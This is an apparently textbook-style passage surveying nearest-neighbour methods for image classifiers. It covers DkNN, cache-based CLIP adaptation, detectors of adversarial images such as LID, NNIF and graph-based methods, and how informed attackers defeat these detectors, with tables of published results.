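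Geirhos and colleagues found that, for the best network, the correct label was among those of the 100 nearest images for almost 98% of inputs. In many of the system's errors, the correct label was therefore present but outvoted, and better weights or a cleaner store could in principle correct these errors. For the remaining 2% or so of inputs, no weighting of those 100 neighbours could give the right answer.

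Some of these failures occur even when the labels are correct. In one example from Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues, the network represented the metal body, dial and hand of a pictured weighing scale as separate things. The nearest stored image had similar-looking parts but belonged to another class. Its label was correct, so relabelling wouldn't help, although adding more pictures of scales might.

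Another option is to find the neighbours with a different network. Tamim, Alim and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Retrieval Geometry Shapes Cache-Based CLIP Adaptation*, using CLIP, which classifies an image by comparing its representation with those of the class names. As test images arrived, the program stored some of them with CLIP's own answers as labels, and used similar stored images to adjust later answers. The researchers kept the stored images and labels the same in every test and changed only the network used to find neighbours.

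| Network used to find neighbours | Neighbours of the correct class, ImageNet-A (%) | Gain on ImageNet-A (points) | Gain on ImageNet-V2 (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP itself | 29.7 | 0.4 | 0.0 |
| DINOv2, small | 26.1 | 1.2 | 0.4 |
| DeiT-III | 46.1 | 8.0 | 5.1 |
| DINOv2, large | 67.3 | 19.4 | 3.2 |

The gains in the table use whichever weight for the neighbours worked best on each test set, which favours the method. When Tamim and colleagues instead chose the weight on ImageNet-V2, a newer test set for the same classes as ImageNet, and applied it to ImageNet-A, the large DINOv2 still gained 19.2 points, but CLIP gained nothing.

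Part of this gain comes from adding a stronger network, since a larger version of CLIP also gained 5.5 points on ImageNet-A. That can't be the whole explanation, because the small DINOv2 gained more despite being a smaller network. With a medium-sized DINOv2, the neighbours corrected about 1,074 of CLIP's errors on the 7,500 images of ImageNet-A but also turned about 377 correct answers into wrong ones.

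The PCNN method of Nguyen and colleagues also uses a second network, which estimates whether two images show the same class. PCNN takes the input's nearest neighbour from each of the classifier's most likely classes, and multiplies the classifier's probability for that class by the second network's score for the input and that neighbour. If the classifier gives "Caspian tern" 0.6 and "elegant tern" 0.3, but the second network gives their neighbours 0.3 and 0.9, the products are 0.18 and 0.27, and the answer changes to "elegant tern".

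Neighbours found with a second network are less useful for explaining the first network's mistake, because they show which images the second network represents as similar, and the first may represent them differently.

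## Flagging adversarial examples from their neighbours

The network assigns an adversarial image to the wrong class, but the image may not look like an ordinary member of that class at every layer. At some layers, most of its nearest neighbours may have other labels, or its distances to them may be unusual. A detector turns one of these signs into a score and flags inputs whose score is suspicious. In the tests described here, the attackers tried to fool the network but did not try to evade the detector.

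### Detection rates and false alarms

The detection rate is the share of adversarial examples that a detector flags, and the false alarm rate is the share of ordinary inputs that it flags. A stricter threshold raises both rates.

The ROC curve plots the detection rate against the false alarm rate at every threshold. The area under this curve, the AUC, is the probability that a random adversarial example gets a more suspicious score than a random ordinary input. A perfect detector has an AUC of 100%, and guessing gives 50%. Suppose three adversarial images score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, and three ordinary ones score 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1. The adversarial image has the higher score in eight of the nine pairs, so the AUC is 89%. A threshold of 0.55 catches two of the three adversarial images with no false alarms, while a threshold of 0.25 catches all three with one false alarm.

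The AUC covers all thresholds, including many that nobody would use. Capelli and colleagues tested feature squeezing, a detector that compares the network's output for an image with its outputs for simplified copies, such as blurred ones. On one network, its AUC was 89% against both the basic iterative method and DeepFool, an attack that moves an image just across the nearest class boundary. But with a threshold that rejected 5% of correctly classified images, it caught 72% of the adversarial images made by the basic iterative method and only 33% of those made by DeepFool.

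Even a low false alarm rate can be a problem when attacks are rare. If 100 of 100,000 images are adversarial, a detector that catches 90% of them and has a false alarm rate of 5% flags 90 adversarial images and 4,995 ordinary ones, so about 98% of its warnings are false. In many published tests, a third to a half of the images are adversarial, which makes this problem easy to overlook.

### DkNN against three standard attacks

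Papernot and McDaniel measured how often DkNN still gave the right label for an adversarial image. The table shows the percentage accuracy of the network alone, then of DkNN.

| Dataset | Fast gradient sign | Basic iterative | Carlini-Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 27.1 → 54.9 | 0.7 → 16.8 | 0.7 → 94.4 |
| SVHN | 9.3 → 28.6 | 4.7 → 17.9 | 4.7 → 80.5 |
| GTSRB | 12.3 → 22.3 | 6.5 → 13.6 | 3.0 → 74.5 |

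DkNN recovers the right label when the neighbours from the original class at the early layers outnumber those from the wrong class at the later layers. It worked well against the Carlini-Wagner attack but still misclassified most of the other adversarial images, except those made with the fast gradient sign method on MNIST.

A wrong label does less harm if the system also flags the input, which DkNN can do when its credibility score is low. The most dangerous adversarial images are therefore those that DkNN mislabels with high credibility. Papernot and McDaniel report that most of DkNN's wrong answers had low credibility, and that when credibility was high, DkNN had often recovered the true label. On the traffic signs, most adversarial images had a credibility below 0.5. The network's softmax confidence in its wrong answers was often above 0.9 for images made with the fast gradient sign and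 basic iterative methods.

This evidence comes from reliability diagrams, which don't give a detection rate for a fixed false alarm rate. A credibility below 0.5 isn't a usable warning sign, because many ordinary inputs can fall below 0.5 too. To judge a stricter threshold, such as 0.1, we would need to know how many adversarial images fall below it.

The basic iterative method was the hardest attack for DkNN on all three datasets, probably because it keeps altering the image after the network's answer has changed. On MNIST it took 100 steps of 0.01, within a total limit of 0.25 per pixel, and each step could make the image more typical of the wrong class. Papernot and McDaniel suspect that the images pick up real features of that class, which would also explain why they often fool other networks.

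The Carlini-Wagner attack instead searches for the smallest change that makes the classifier wrong. Papernot and McDaniel ran it with a setting that accepts any lead for the wrong class, so the image was likely to keep similar neighbours in the early layers. If the attack were set to require a larger lead, DkNN would probably recover less than the 94.4% of labels shown in the table.

### Neighbours at a single layer

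A detector can also leave the network's answer alone and use neighbours only to decide whether to accept it. Carrara, Falchi and colleagues (2017), in *Detecting adversarial example attacks to deep neural networks*, did this at a single hidden layer of OverFeat, an image classifier for ImageNet. For an input $x$ that the network puts in class $c$, the score is

$$s(x,c) = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{k} w_i\,[c_i = c]}{\sum_{i=1}^{k} w_i}$$

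where $c_i$ is the label of neighbour $i$, and the bracket equals 1 if that label is $c$ and 0 otherwise. The weight $w_i$ can be 1 for every neighbour, 1 divided by the neighbour's rank, or 1 divided by its squared distance. The system accepts the network's answer if the score is above a threshold.

They searched for 1,000 neighbours, roughly the number of training images per class. An image is accepted if its predicted class scores above a threshold, even if another class scores higher. The useful thresholds were very low. With squared-distance weights, a threshold of about 0.002 kept more than 98% of correctly classified images. It rejected over 40% of the adversarial images made with the fast gradient sign method and over 50% of those made with L-BFGS, an early attack that searches for a small change leading to a chosen wrong class. ImageNet has 1,000 classes, so an unrelated class would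 make up about 0.001 of the neighbours by chance.

A higher threshold catches more attacks but also rejects more ordinary images. When the false alarm rate equalled the share of missed attacks, the detector judged 86.5% of the L-BFGS images and 83.5% of the fast gradient sign images correctly. It was much worse at finding ordinary images that the network had misclassified, judging only 63.6% correctly.

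Accuracy for the two attacks combined was about 70% with the raw activations. It rose to 85% when Carrara and colleagues compressed the activations to 256 numbers and rescaled these so that each varied equally across the training set.

The attacks were also fairly easy to catch, because the target class was chosen at random and was usually unrelated to the image. A revolver classified as a mousetrap scored 0.00. The highest scores went to images that resembled their wrong class, such as a basenji (a breed of dog) classified as an Arctic fox, which scored 0.13. An attacker who accepts any wrong class will often end up with a similar one.

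In a follow-up, *Adversarial image detection in deep neural networks*, Carrara, Falchi and colleagues (2018) compared layers of Inception-v3, a newer network. The table gives the percentage of images that the detector judged correctly at three of the 12 layers, again at the threshold where the two error rates were equal.

| Layer | Single-step attack | Iterative attack |
|---|---|---|
| Early (mixed 5b) | 59.5 | 63.0 |
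| Middle (mixed 6d) | 71.6 | 85.0 |
| Last (mixed 7c) | 74.5 | 52.8 |

At the last layer, the detector did little better than guessing on the iterative attack, presumably because the attack had moved the images among training examples of the wrong class. The early layer did poorly because it doesn't separate the classes well enough for neighbours' labels to be informative. A layer in between worked best for this attack, but the last layer was best for single-step images, so choosing the best layer requires knowing the attack.

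At the middle layer, the iterative attack was easier to detect than the single-step attack, the opposite of DkNN's results. This may be because the target classes were random. Twenty small steps can move an image into an unrelated class, while a single step may leave it in a class similar to its own.

### Local intrinsic dimensionality

Other detectors ignore the neighbours' labels and use only their distances. The one in *Characterizing Adversarial Subspaces Using Local Intrinsic Dimensionality* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2018) measures how quickly the number of neighbours grows with distance.

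On a flat surface, doubling the radius of a circle multiplies its area by four, so it should contain about four times as many evenly spread points. In ten dimensions, doubling the radius multiplies the volume by 1,024. Most of the points inside then lie near the outer edge, and the distances to the neighbours are all similar. Local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) works backwards from the distances to the number of dimensions:

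$$\text{LID}(x) \approx \frac{k}{\ln\frac{r_k}{r_1} + \ln\frac{r_k}{r_2} + \dots + \ln\frac{r_k}{r_k}}$$

where $k$ is the number of neighbours and $r_i$ is the distance from $x$ to the $i$-th nearest. With four neighbours at distances of 0.2, 0.4, 0.7 and 1.0, the estimate is about 1.4. With distances of 0.8, 0.9, 0.95 and 1.0, it is about 10.5. Multiplying all the distances by ten changes nothing, because only their ratios matter.

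LID can therefore differ between two points whose neighbours are equally far away on average. In an example from Ma and colleagues, an ordinary point and an adversarial point each have 50 neighbours at an average distance of 0.19, but the LID is 1.53 for the ordinary point and 4.36 for the adversarial one.

They expect adversarial examples to have a high LID because ordinary images vary in relatively few ways, such as the slant of a digit or the thickness of the pen. An attack can change every pixel independently, which moves the image slightly away from ordinary images in directions where those images don't normally vary. Its neighbours may then come from several classes and lie on many sides of it. In their tests, adversarial examples did have a higher LID, and the difference grew in the deeper layers.

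To build a detector, Ma and colleagues calculate the LID at every layer and train a logistic regression model to combine the results. To save time, they look for neighbours in a random batch of training examples instead of the whole set. Using 20 neighbours from a batch of 100 was enough. The detector learns from ordinary images, adversarial images and images with random noise as large as the adversarial change. It has to treat the noisy images as harmless, so it can't just flag every altered image.

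*Unity is strength* (Craighero, Angaroni and colleagues, 2021) tested LID on a ResNet for CIFAR-10. The AUC was 99.7% for the fast gradient sign method and 96.5% for the basic iterative method, but only 88.6% for DeepFool and 82.3% for Carlini-Wagner. DkNN, by contrast, had its best results against Carlini-Wagner. A very small change to the input leaves many of the neighbours' labels intact at early layers, which helps DkNN recover the right answer, but it may also leave the pattern of distances close to normal.

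LID can also fail against attackers with less information. *On the Limitation of Local Intrinsic Dimensionality* (Lu, Chen and Yu, 2018) found it ineffective when the adversarial examples came from a different network. Such attacks are practical because the attacker doesn't need access to the target network.

### Neighbours and the most influential training examples

A nearest neighbour isn't necessarily a training example that influenced the prediction. Cohen, Sapiro and Giryes (2019), in *Detecting Adversarial Samples Using Influence Functions and Nearest Neighbors*, base a detector on how well the two match. They expect the most influential examples to be close to an ordinary image but not to an adversarial one. Their method, NNIF, has three steps:

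1. An influence function ranks the training examples by how much each one helped or harmed the network's prediction.
2. For the most helpful and most harmful examples, the program records the distance to the input at a hidden layer. It also records each example's rank, so the nearest training example has rank 1.
3. A logistic regression model uses these ranks and distances to decide whether the input is adversarial.

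For instance, the most helpful example might be the fifth-nearest neighbour of an ordinary image but rank in the thousands for the adversarial version.

Cohen and colleagues compared NNIF with three other detectors on six attacks. One was a version of DkNN with a logistic regression model trained on the p-values. Another used the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an input is from the average of the nearest class and gives more weight to deviations in directions where the training examples vary little. The table gives some of the AUCs in per cent. Projected gradient descent is an attack similar to the basic iterative method.

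| Detector | CIFAR-10, projected gradient descent | CIFAR-10, Carlini-Wagner | CIFAR-100, Carlini-Wagner | CIFAR-100, DeepFool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DkNN, adapted | 86.8 | 96.9 | 93.8 | 76.7 |
| LID | 93.2 | 97.8 | 67.8 | 51.6 |
| Mahalanobis | 94.7 | 96.5 | 74.4 | 62.1 |
| NNIF | 98.3 | 99.5 | 96.5 | 77.2 |

NNIF was the best detector in most of the tests, but on CIFAR-100 the adapted DkNN nearly matched it against DeepFool and beat it against another attack. LID performed close to chance in that DeepFool test.

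The match between neighbours and influential examples may matter less than the idea behind NNIF implies. Against DeepFool on CIFAR-10, the distances to the most helpful examples alone gave an AUC of 99.79%, compared with 99.82% for all the ranks and distances together. Those distances still depend on the influence function, which is the slow part because it has to score the training examples again for every new image. Cohen and colleagues used a random 10,000 of the 49,000 training examples for each test image and still consider the method too slow for real-time use.

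### A graph of neighbours

*Adversarial Example Detection Using Latent Neighborhood Graph* (Abusnaina, Wu and colleagues, 2021) also uses the relationships between neighbours. Its reference set contains ordinary images and an adversarial version of each. For a new input, the program finds the five nearest reference images at the last hidden layer, then the five nearest to each of those, and selects a group from them. It connects every image in the group to the input, and connects two of them to each other if they are close enough. A second neural network uses this graph and the images' representations to classify the input as adversarial or not.

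When Abusnaina and colleagues trained and tested the detector on the same attack, its AUC on CIFAR-10 was 99.9% for the fast gradient sign method, 91.4% for projected gradient descent and 89.7% for Carlini-Wagner. The detector took about 1.5 seconds per image.

Much of the benefit seems to come from the adversarial images in the reference set. With a simpler graph of nearest neighbours, adding them raised the AUC for detecting projected gradient descent attacks from 54.3% to 85.8%. With the full method, which learns how to connect the images, the AUC rose from 85.6% to 91.4%. Known adversarial examples give the detector something to compare a new attack with, but this helps only if the new attack resembles the old ones.

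### Combined scores and unfamiliar attacks

Different detectors miss different images, so Craighero and colleagues combined three of them in a method called ENAD. At each of four layers, it calculates LID, the Mahalanobis distance and a score from a one-class support vector machine, which learns a boundary around the training examples and measures where an input lies relative to it. Of the three scores, only LID uses nearest neighbours. A logistic regression model turns the 12 scores into a probability that the input is adversarial.

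ENAD had the highest AUC in 22 of 24 combinations of network, dataset and attack. It helped most with the difficult attacks. For DeepFool on CIFAR-10, it had an AUC of 89.4% on one network, compared with 85.2% for the best single detector.

Craighero and colleagues also compared the layers of that network and found the last one most useful for detecting the basic iterative method, although Carrara and colleagues' score failed at that layer against a similar attack. The difference may arise because Carrara and colleagues' score relies on the neighbours' labels. Even when all of an adversarial image's neighbours come from the wrong class, its distance from them can reveal that it lies in an unusual place, which a count of labels can't show.

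ENAD, LID, NNIF and the graph method all need adversarial examples for training, as does the usual form of the Mahalanobis detector. DkNN in its original form and Carrara and colleagues' score don't, and ordinary images are enough to set their thresholds. Training on adversarial examples helps detect familiar attacks but can make detection of unfamiliar ones worse. The table shows the AUCs for the basic iterative method on CIFAR-100, using one of Craighero and colleagues' networks.

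| Detector | Trained on the same attack | Trained on the fast gradient sign method |
|---|---|---|
| LID | 98.1 | 31.5 |
| Mahalanobis | 99.1 | 98.1 |
| One-class support vector machine | 99.3 | 95.8 |
| ENAD | 99.5 | 60.3 |

An AUC of 31.5% is worse than guessing. The LID detector was trained on images from the single-step attack, and it tended to rate the iterative images as less likely to be adversarial than ordinary ones. ENAD did much worse than two of its components, probably because it gave LID too much weight. Craighero and colleagues accept that choosing the weights may be difficult, or even impossible, when the attack is unknown.

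The graph method also did worse on attacks it had not been trained on. When Abusnaina and colleagues trained it only on Carlini-Wagner images from CIFAR-10, its AUC fell from 91.4% to 63.1% for projected gradient descent and from 84.0% to 58.5% for AutoAttack, which combines several attacks. On ImageNet, its AUC for projected gradient descent was still 89.6%. NNIF did better on unfamiliar attacks. After training on the fast gradient sign method, it had an AUC of 93.9% for projected gradient descent on CIFAR-10.

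### Newer detectors that use layers without neighbours

More recent methods still check a network's hidden layers, but often without searching for neighbours. MACS, a December 2025 method by Capelli and colleagues, uses clusters instead of individual neighbours and doesn't need adversarial examples for training.

The test used CIFAR-100 and VGG16, a convolutional network, and included only adversarial images that had changed a correct answer. "Caught" is the detection rate with a threshold that rejects 5% of correctly classified images. All figures are percentages.

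| Attack | AUC, softmax confidence | AUC, MACS | Caught by softmax confidence | Caught by MACS | Caught by feature squeezing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic iterative | 51 | 78 | 18 | 23 | 72 |
| Projected gradient descent | 50 | 79 | 15 | 27 | 68 |
| Carlini-Wagner | 96 | 90 | 70 | 50 | 84 |
| DeepFool | 96 | 93 | 81 | 64 | 33 |

Softmax confidence alone detected Carlini-Wagner and DeepFool images better than MACS did. With the settings in this test, these attacks leave the wrong class only slightly ahead, so low confidence identifies their images. The two iterative attacks produce high confidence in the wrong class, which makes softmax confidence useless for detecting them. High scores against Carlini-Wagner, including DkNN's, are therefore weak evidence for a detector unless it also beats a simple confidence threshold.

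MACS had a much higher AUC than softmax confidence for the iterative attacks, but it still missed about three quarters of the images from these attacks at a 5% false alarm rate. It did better on a vision transformer, where it detected 49% of the basic iterative images, compared with 31% for softmax confidence. Feature squeezing detected more attacks on VGG16 overall, but it took about 290 times as long as the network itself, compared with 2.8 times for MACS.

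MACS had no clear advantage in detecting the network's ordinary mistakes. On VGG16, its AUC for telling correct answers from wrong ones was 83%, compared with 87% for softmax confidence.

*NeuroTrace* (2026) also uses a graph, but of activity inside the network rather than of training examples. The graph records what an input activates and how signals pass from layer to layer, to capture connections that a detector misses if it examines each layer separately. The tests cover malware as well as images. *A Unified Detection Framework for AI-Related Content and Artifacts* (2026) uses a ResNet's hidden representations and still compares its method with two 2018 detectors, LID and the Mahalanobis detector.

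### Why scores from different papers rarely match

The same detector can look excellent in one paper and nearly useless in another. The table shows AUCs on CIFAR-10 from three papers that all used ResNets.

| Detector and attack | Cohen and colleagues | Craighero and colleagues | Abusnaina and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| DkNN, fast gradient sign | 87.8 | not tested | 61.5 |
| DkNN, Carlini-Wagner | 96.9 | not tested | 61.5 |
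| LID, fast gradient sign | 98.2 | 99.7 | 73.6 |
| LID, Carlini-Wagner | 97.8 | 82.3 | 55.6 |

Attacks with the same name can differ a lot between papers. Abusnaina and colleagues used the smallest change that still fooled the network more than half of the time, and smaller changes make adversarial images harder to detect. Their version of Carlini-Wagner limits the largest change to any pixel, whereas the other two papers use the ℓ2 norm.

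The two studies also used different versions of DkNN. Cohen and colleagues applied it only to the last hidden layer because it gave very poor results when they used all the layers. Abusnaina and colleagues used the outputs of all the network's blocks, which may explain part of their low scores for DkNN. Both versions differ from the original, which calculates credibility by adding up the neighbours' labels over every layer.

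Each of these papers also introduces a new detector and reports that it does best in most tests. Researchers have more reason to tune their own method than the ones they compare it with, so an older detector may score low partly because of how they set it up. Comparisons within a paper are still more reliable than comparisons between papers, because the images and the network are the same.

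## How the detectors fare against an informed attacker

The detection rates so far are for attackers who tried to fool only the network. An informed attacker knows how the detector works and looks for an image that fools both the network and the detector. Designers can't rely on keeping a method secret, especially after publishing it, so they need to know how well it works against such an attacker.

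In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences from a leading machine learning conference, all with published evidence that they could withstand informed attackers. They broke six completely and one partly. They point out that one successful attack is enough to break a defence, whereas its designers would have to show that no attack can succeed.

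Most attacks use the network's gradients to work out which small changes to the pixels would help. Athalye and colleagues found that seven of the nine methods made these gradients useless, so standard attacks failed even though adversarial images existed. A vote among neighbours has a similar effect. The vote changes only when one training example replaces another among the nearest, so a tiny change to a pixel usually leaves it the same, and the gradient doesn't help the attacker choose which pixels to change. A nearest-neighbour classifier can therefore look safe merely because the attack relied on gradients.

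### The test by DkNN's authors

Papernot and McDaniel tested DkNN against an attacker who knew the method and had the training set. The attack concentrated on the network's first layer. It changed DkNN's answer for 19.6% of MNIST images, with a maximum pixel change of 0.3, and for 70.0% of SVHN images, with a maximum of 0.1.

They reply that many of the altered images had become ambiguous to people or had turned into the digit that DkNN predicted. They see this as a problem with the usual definition of robustness, which requires the same answer for every image within a fixed distance of the original. They suggest a measure of distance closer to human perception, perhaps one used to evaluate image compression. Ambiguity is less of a problem with malware, because researchers can run an altered program to see what it does.

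The reply is somewhat convincing, since a pixel change of 0.3 is large. But the evidence for it is a set of altered images, with no count of how people labelled them, so it's unclear how many of the successful attacks it explains.

The informed attack's success rates are also suspiciously low. The basic iterative method, which ignores DkNN, fooled it on about 83% of MNIST images with a pixel change of 0.25, smaller than the informed attack's. On SVHN, it fooled DkNN on about 82% of images with half the informed attack's pixel change. An informed attacker can also use a standard attack, so a good informed attack should do at least as well. This suggests that the informed attack was weak, so its low success rates are poor evidence that DkNN resists informed attackers.

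### A stronger attack on MNIST

Sitawarin and Wagner rebuilt DkNN in 2019 with the original network design and settings. Their attacker knew every detail of the system, including the calibration set, and took every layer into account. They also reran the earlier attack for comparison. The table's credibility figures for altered images cover only those that DkNN misclassified.

| Images | DkNN's accuracy (%) | Average credibility |
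|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 98.83 | 0.66 |
| Pixel change up to 0.2, earlier attack | 88.91 | 0.08 |
| Pixel change up to 0.2, new attack | 17.44 | 0.10 |
| ℓ2 change of about 3.4, earlier attack | 50.04 | 0.14 |
| ℓ2 change of about 3.4, new attack | 0.59 | 0.38 |

With a maximum pixel change of 0.3, the new attack reduced accuracy to zero.

Ambiguous images probably explain only a small part of this. Sitawarin and Wagner noticed a few altered images that a person might label differently, such as a 4 whose top had closed so that it looked like a 9. These were more common when they limited the ℓ2 norm of the change. When they limited the change to each pixel instead, the attack usually spread the change over the whole image without altering which digit it showed. No one asked a group of people to label the images.

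The basic iterative method had already fooled DkNN about as often with a slightly larger pixel change, so it matters more whether the credibility score identifies the wrong answers.

### The cost of a credibility threshold

Most of the successful attacks had a credibility below 0.1, while about 55% of the unaltered images had a credibility above 0.9. But when Sitawarin and Wagner rejected every image below 0.1, 28% of the successful attacks still passed at a pixel change of 0.2, and 43% passed at 0.3. Out of 1,000 images altered by up to 0.2, DkNN would misclassify about 826 and accept about 231 of those wrong answers. At 0.3, it would accept about 430 wrong answers.

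The threshold also lowered accuracy on unaltered images from 98.83% to 91.15%, counting every rejected image as an error. The filter rejected between 7.7% and 8.9% of these images, depending on how many misclassified images it also rejected. That rate is within the conformal guarantee, which allows a threshold of 0.1 to reject up to about a tenth of clean images.

Sitawarin and Wagner consider 91.15% very low for MNIST, and it is for a classifier that has to answer every time. If a person checks the rejected images, most of the correct answers among them aren't lost, but that person has to look at roughly one image in twelve.

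They also expect a threshold to be less attractive on SVHN and GTSRB, where more ordinary images have low credibility. But the guarantee applies to any dataset with a representative calibration set, and the share of ordinary images rejected on MNIST is already close to the guaranteed limit, so the share is unlikely to be much higher on SVHN or GTSRB. A threshold of 0.01 would reject at most about 1% of ordinary images, but it would also let more attacks through.

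The share of attacks that pass could well be higher than 28%, because Sitawarin and Wagner designed the attack to find small changes and didn't try to maximise credibility. They still regard credibility as a more robust warning sign than softmax confidence.

### Comparison with adversarial training

The best-known alternative to a detector is adversarial training, in which the network learns to give adversarial examples their correct labels. *Minimum-Norm Adversarial Examples on KNN and KNN-Based Models* (Sitawarin and Wagner, 2020) compared it with several hybrids of networks and nearest neighbours by measuring how much, on average, an attack had to change an MNIST image before the classifier got it wrong. A larger average change means the classifier is harder to fool.

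The figures use the ℓ2 norm. Turning *n* pixels from black to white changes an image by √*n*, so 1.4 corresponds to about two pixels and 2.8 to about eight. An attack normally makes smaller changes to many more pixels. For each classifier, the researchers used the first 100 test images that it classified correctly, and their new attack succeeded on all of them.

| Classifier | Accuracy on unaltered images (%) | Average change needed, 2019 attack | Average change needed, 2020 attack |
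|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 98.8 | not tested | 1.40* |
| Network with adversarial training | 96.5 | not tested | 2.83* |
| Nearest neighbours of raw pixels | 96.7 | 3.32 | 2.19 |
| Nearest neighbours at the last hidden layer | 99.1 | 2.10 | 1.52 |
| DkNN | 98.8 | 1.99 | 1.75 |
| DkNN on a network with adversarial training | 97.7 | 2.68 | 2.46 |

*These figures come from the Carlini-Wagner attack, because the networks don't use neighbours.

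An attacker had to change an input about a quarter more to fool DkNN than to fool the ordinary network, and DkNN lost almost no accuracy. Adversarial training doubled the required change but lowered accuracy by 2.3 percentage points. Combining DkNN with an adversarially trained network recovered about half of that loss, but the classifier was then easier to fool than the adversarially trained network alone. The comparison isn't exact because the attacks differ.

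The two columns of attack results show that a conclusion can depend heavily on the attack. Under the 2019 attack, nearest neighbours of raw pixels seemed harder to fool than the adversarially trained network. The 2020 attack lowered the nearest-neighbour figure from 3.32 to 2.19, well below the figure for adversarial training. Even the newer figures are upper limits, since a better attack might succeed with smaller changes.

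Sitawarin and Wagner also tested a method by Dubey and colleagues that compresses the representations from several layers into one list before searching for neighbours. An attacker could fool it with an average change of only 1.26, less than the undefended network required. Dubey and colleagues developed their method for ImageNet, though, so this result on MNIST doesn't establish that it fails on ImageNet.

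Adversarial training can reduce accuracy on unaltered images much more when the data is harder. *Deep Adversarially-Enhanced k-Nearest Neighbors* (2021) describes DkNN's robustness on an ordinary CIFAR-10 network as poor, and combines neighbours with an adversarially trained network. The combination improved robustness against projected gradient descent by 68.2% on MNIST and 50.4% on CIFAR-10. Accuracy on unaltered images fell by 0.9% on MNIST and 13.3% on CIFAR-10.

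### Evidence that credibility can still help

A change of 1.75 is enough to make DkNN give a wrong answer, but usually one with very low credibility. In the 2020 experiments, Sitawarin and Wagner also looked for altered images with high credibility. DkNN used 75 neighbours at each of four layers, so each image had 300 neighbours. When about 98% of these had the wrong label, the credibility was at least 0.275 and the average change needed was 3.39. When all of them had the wrong label, the credibility was 1 and the change needed was 4.03, equivalent to turning about 16 pixels from black to white.

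People could clearly see changes of this size, and the images had taken on features of the wrong digit. Sitawarin and Wagner therefore thought credibility might be a good filter after all, at least for MNIST and attacks measured by the ℓ2 norm. They added that a better attack could prove them wrong.

This fits the 2019 results better than it first appears to. The successful attacks that changed pixels by up to 0.2 had an average ℓ2 change of 3.48, which is also large. In both experiments, attacks that got past a credibility check generally changed the image a lot.

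Whether a large change would mislead a person depends on how it is spread across the image. An ℓ2 change of 3.48 spread evenly over MNIST's 784 pixels alters each pixel by only about 0.12, which may produce a grey haze with the original digit still readable. The same total change concentrated on a few strokes can turn a 4 into a 9. The 2020 result is therefore encouraging mainly for attacks that concentrate the change. If nobody looks at the images in an automatic system, even a visible change offers no protection.

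### Why agreement across layers is a weak barrier

Papernot and McDaniel argue that checking the neighbours at every layer constrains an attacker. An image whose neighbours are 5s in the last layer but 6s in the first would receive conflicting votes. To get high credibility, an attacker has to account for the neighbours at every layer, which is harder than changing only the network's final answer.

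All the layers depend on the same pixels, so they don't provide independent evidence. A single change to the image can move its representations at every layer towards the same wrong class.

Suppose each of four layers would expose half of all attacks. If the layers failed independently, only one attack in 16 would get past all four. But if the attacks that fool one layer also fool the others, half would get through. The real figure could be anywhere in between, and an informed attacker looks for changes that fool several layers at once.

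The attacker can also change DkNN's answer without changing the majority label at every layer, because DkNN adds up the votes from all the layers. Suppose 60 of an altered image's 75 neighbours at the first layer still have the correct label, but only five do at each of the other three. The correct label then gets 75 of the 300 votes, and a single wrong label can get the other 225. The 6 that became a 5 was a similar case, as its neighbours at the first layer were still mostly 6s.

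Those 75 correct neighbours would still make the credibility very low on MNIST, where even about six dissenting neighbours can reduce it to 0.275. To raise the credibility, the attacker would also have to change the first layer's neighbours. That layer is close to the raw pixels, which probably explains why high credibility required such visible changes.

This protection may be weaker for photographs. Even unaltered photographs often have neighbours from other classes at early layers, so the calibration set would contain many images with conflicting votes, and DkNN would treat more disagreement as normal. The 2019 and 2020 evaluations used only MNIST, so they can't show whether this happens. Sitawarin and Wagner chose MNIST because earlier research suggested that other tasks are even easier to attack, but they leave tests on ImageNet and deeper networks to future work.

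### Informed tests of later detectors

Researchers have tested several other neighbour-based detectors against attackers with some knowledge of them, mostly in the papers that introduced the detectors. Both the results and how much the attacker knew vary from test to test.

LID, which uses the distances to neighbours, did badly even without an informed attacker. Ma and colleagues had tried and failed to evade it, but Athalye and colleagues succeeded with adversarial images that the network misclassified with high confidence, made without regard to the detector. With a maximum pixel change of 0.031 on CIFAR-10, accuracy under attack was 5%. Ma and colleagues told Athalye's group that they hadn't intended LID as a defence. Training the detector on such images doesn't seem to solve the problem. When Lu and colleagues trained it on adversarial images with a range of confidence levels, it did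 poorly at every level.

Cohen and colleagues reported better results for NNIF, which compares an image's neighbours with the training examples that most influenced the prediction. They altered 4,000 CIFAR-10 images with an attack designed to evade NNIF. The table shows the percentage of images that each detector judged correctly.

| Detector | Ordinary Carlini-Wagner attack | Attack designed for NNIF |
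|---|---|---|
| NNIF | 91.95 | 90.81 |
| DkNN, adapted | 93.45 | 90.99 |
| LID | 91.43 | 89.74 |
| Mahalanobis | 90.70 | 92.29 |

The test is too limited to support Cohen and colleagues' conclusion that NNIF is robust to an informed attacker. The attacker knew the method and the training data but not the detector's parameters, and targeted only one layer. The figures for the other three detectors are even weaker evidence about informed attackers, because the attack wasn't designed for those detectors.

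*A General Framework For Detecting Anomalous Inputs to DNN Classifiers* (2020) introduces JTLA, a detector similar to DkNN. At each layer, JTLA compares the counts of the neighbours' labels with the counts typical for the predicted class. In some of its tests, the attacker knew everything about the network but only part of the detector, and might not know the detector's threshold or which layers it used. JTLA did best in almost all the tests on CIFAR-10 and SVHN, including most of those with this attacker. DkNN did well in some cases and failed in others, while LID did poorly in nearly all.

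*Deep Latent Defence* (2019) searches for neighbours in representations from additional networks called encoders. Its detection performance on MNIST was 96.5% against a simple attack on the whole system. The paper reports that it still caught a high proportion of images from a stronger attack on MNIST and SVHN. As with DkNN, a later attack by other researchers could give a very different result.

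In *Learning to Verify*, Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026) designed attacks against four detectors that don't search for neighbours. The detectors used softmax confidence, a related score called energy, a simplified Mahalanobis distance or patterns of activations. The tests used three small image datasets and a maximum pixel change of about 0.031, and between 97% and 100% of the successful attacks got past the detectors. On CIFAR-10, the AUCs were about 3% or less, so the adversarial images nearly always looked less suspicious than ordinary ones. The Mahalanobis detector in Cohen and colleagues' table did well against an attack designed for NNIF, but a simpler version failed almost completely when the attack was designed for it.

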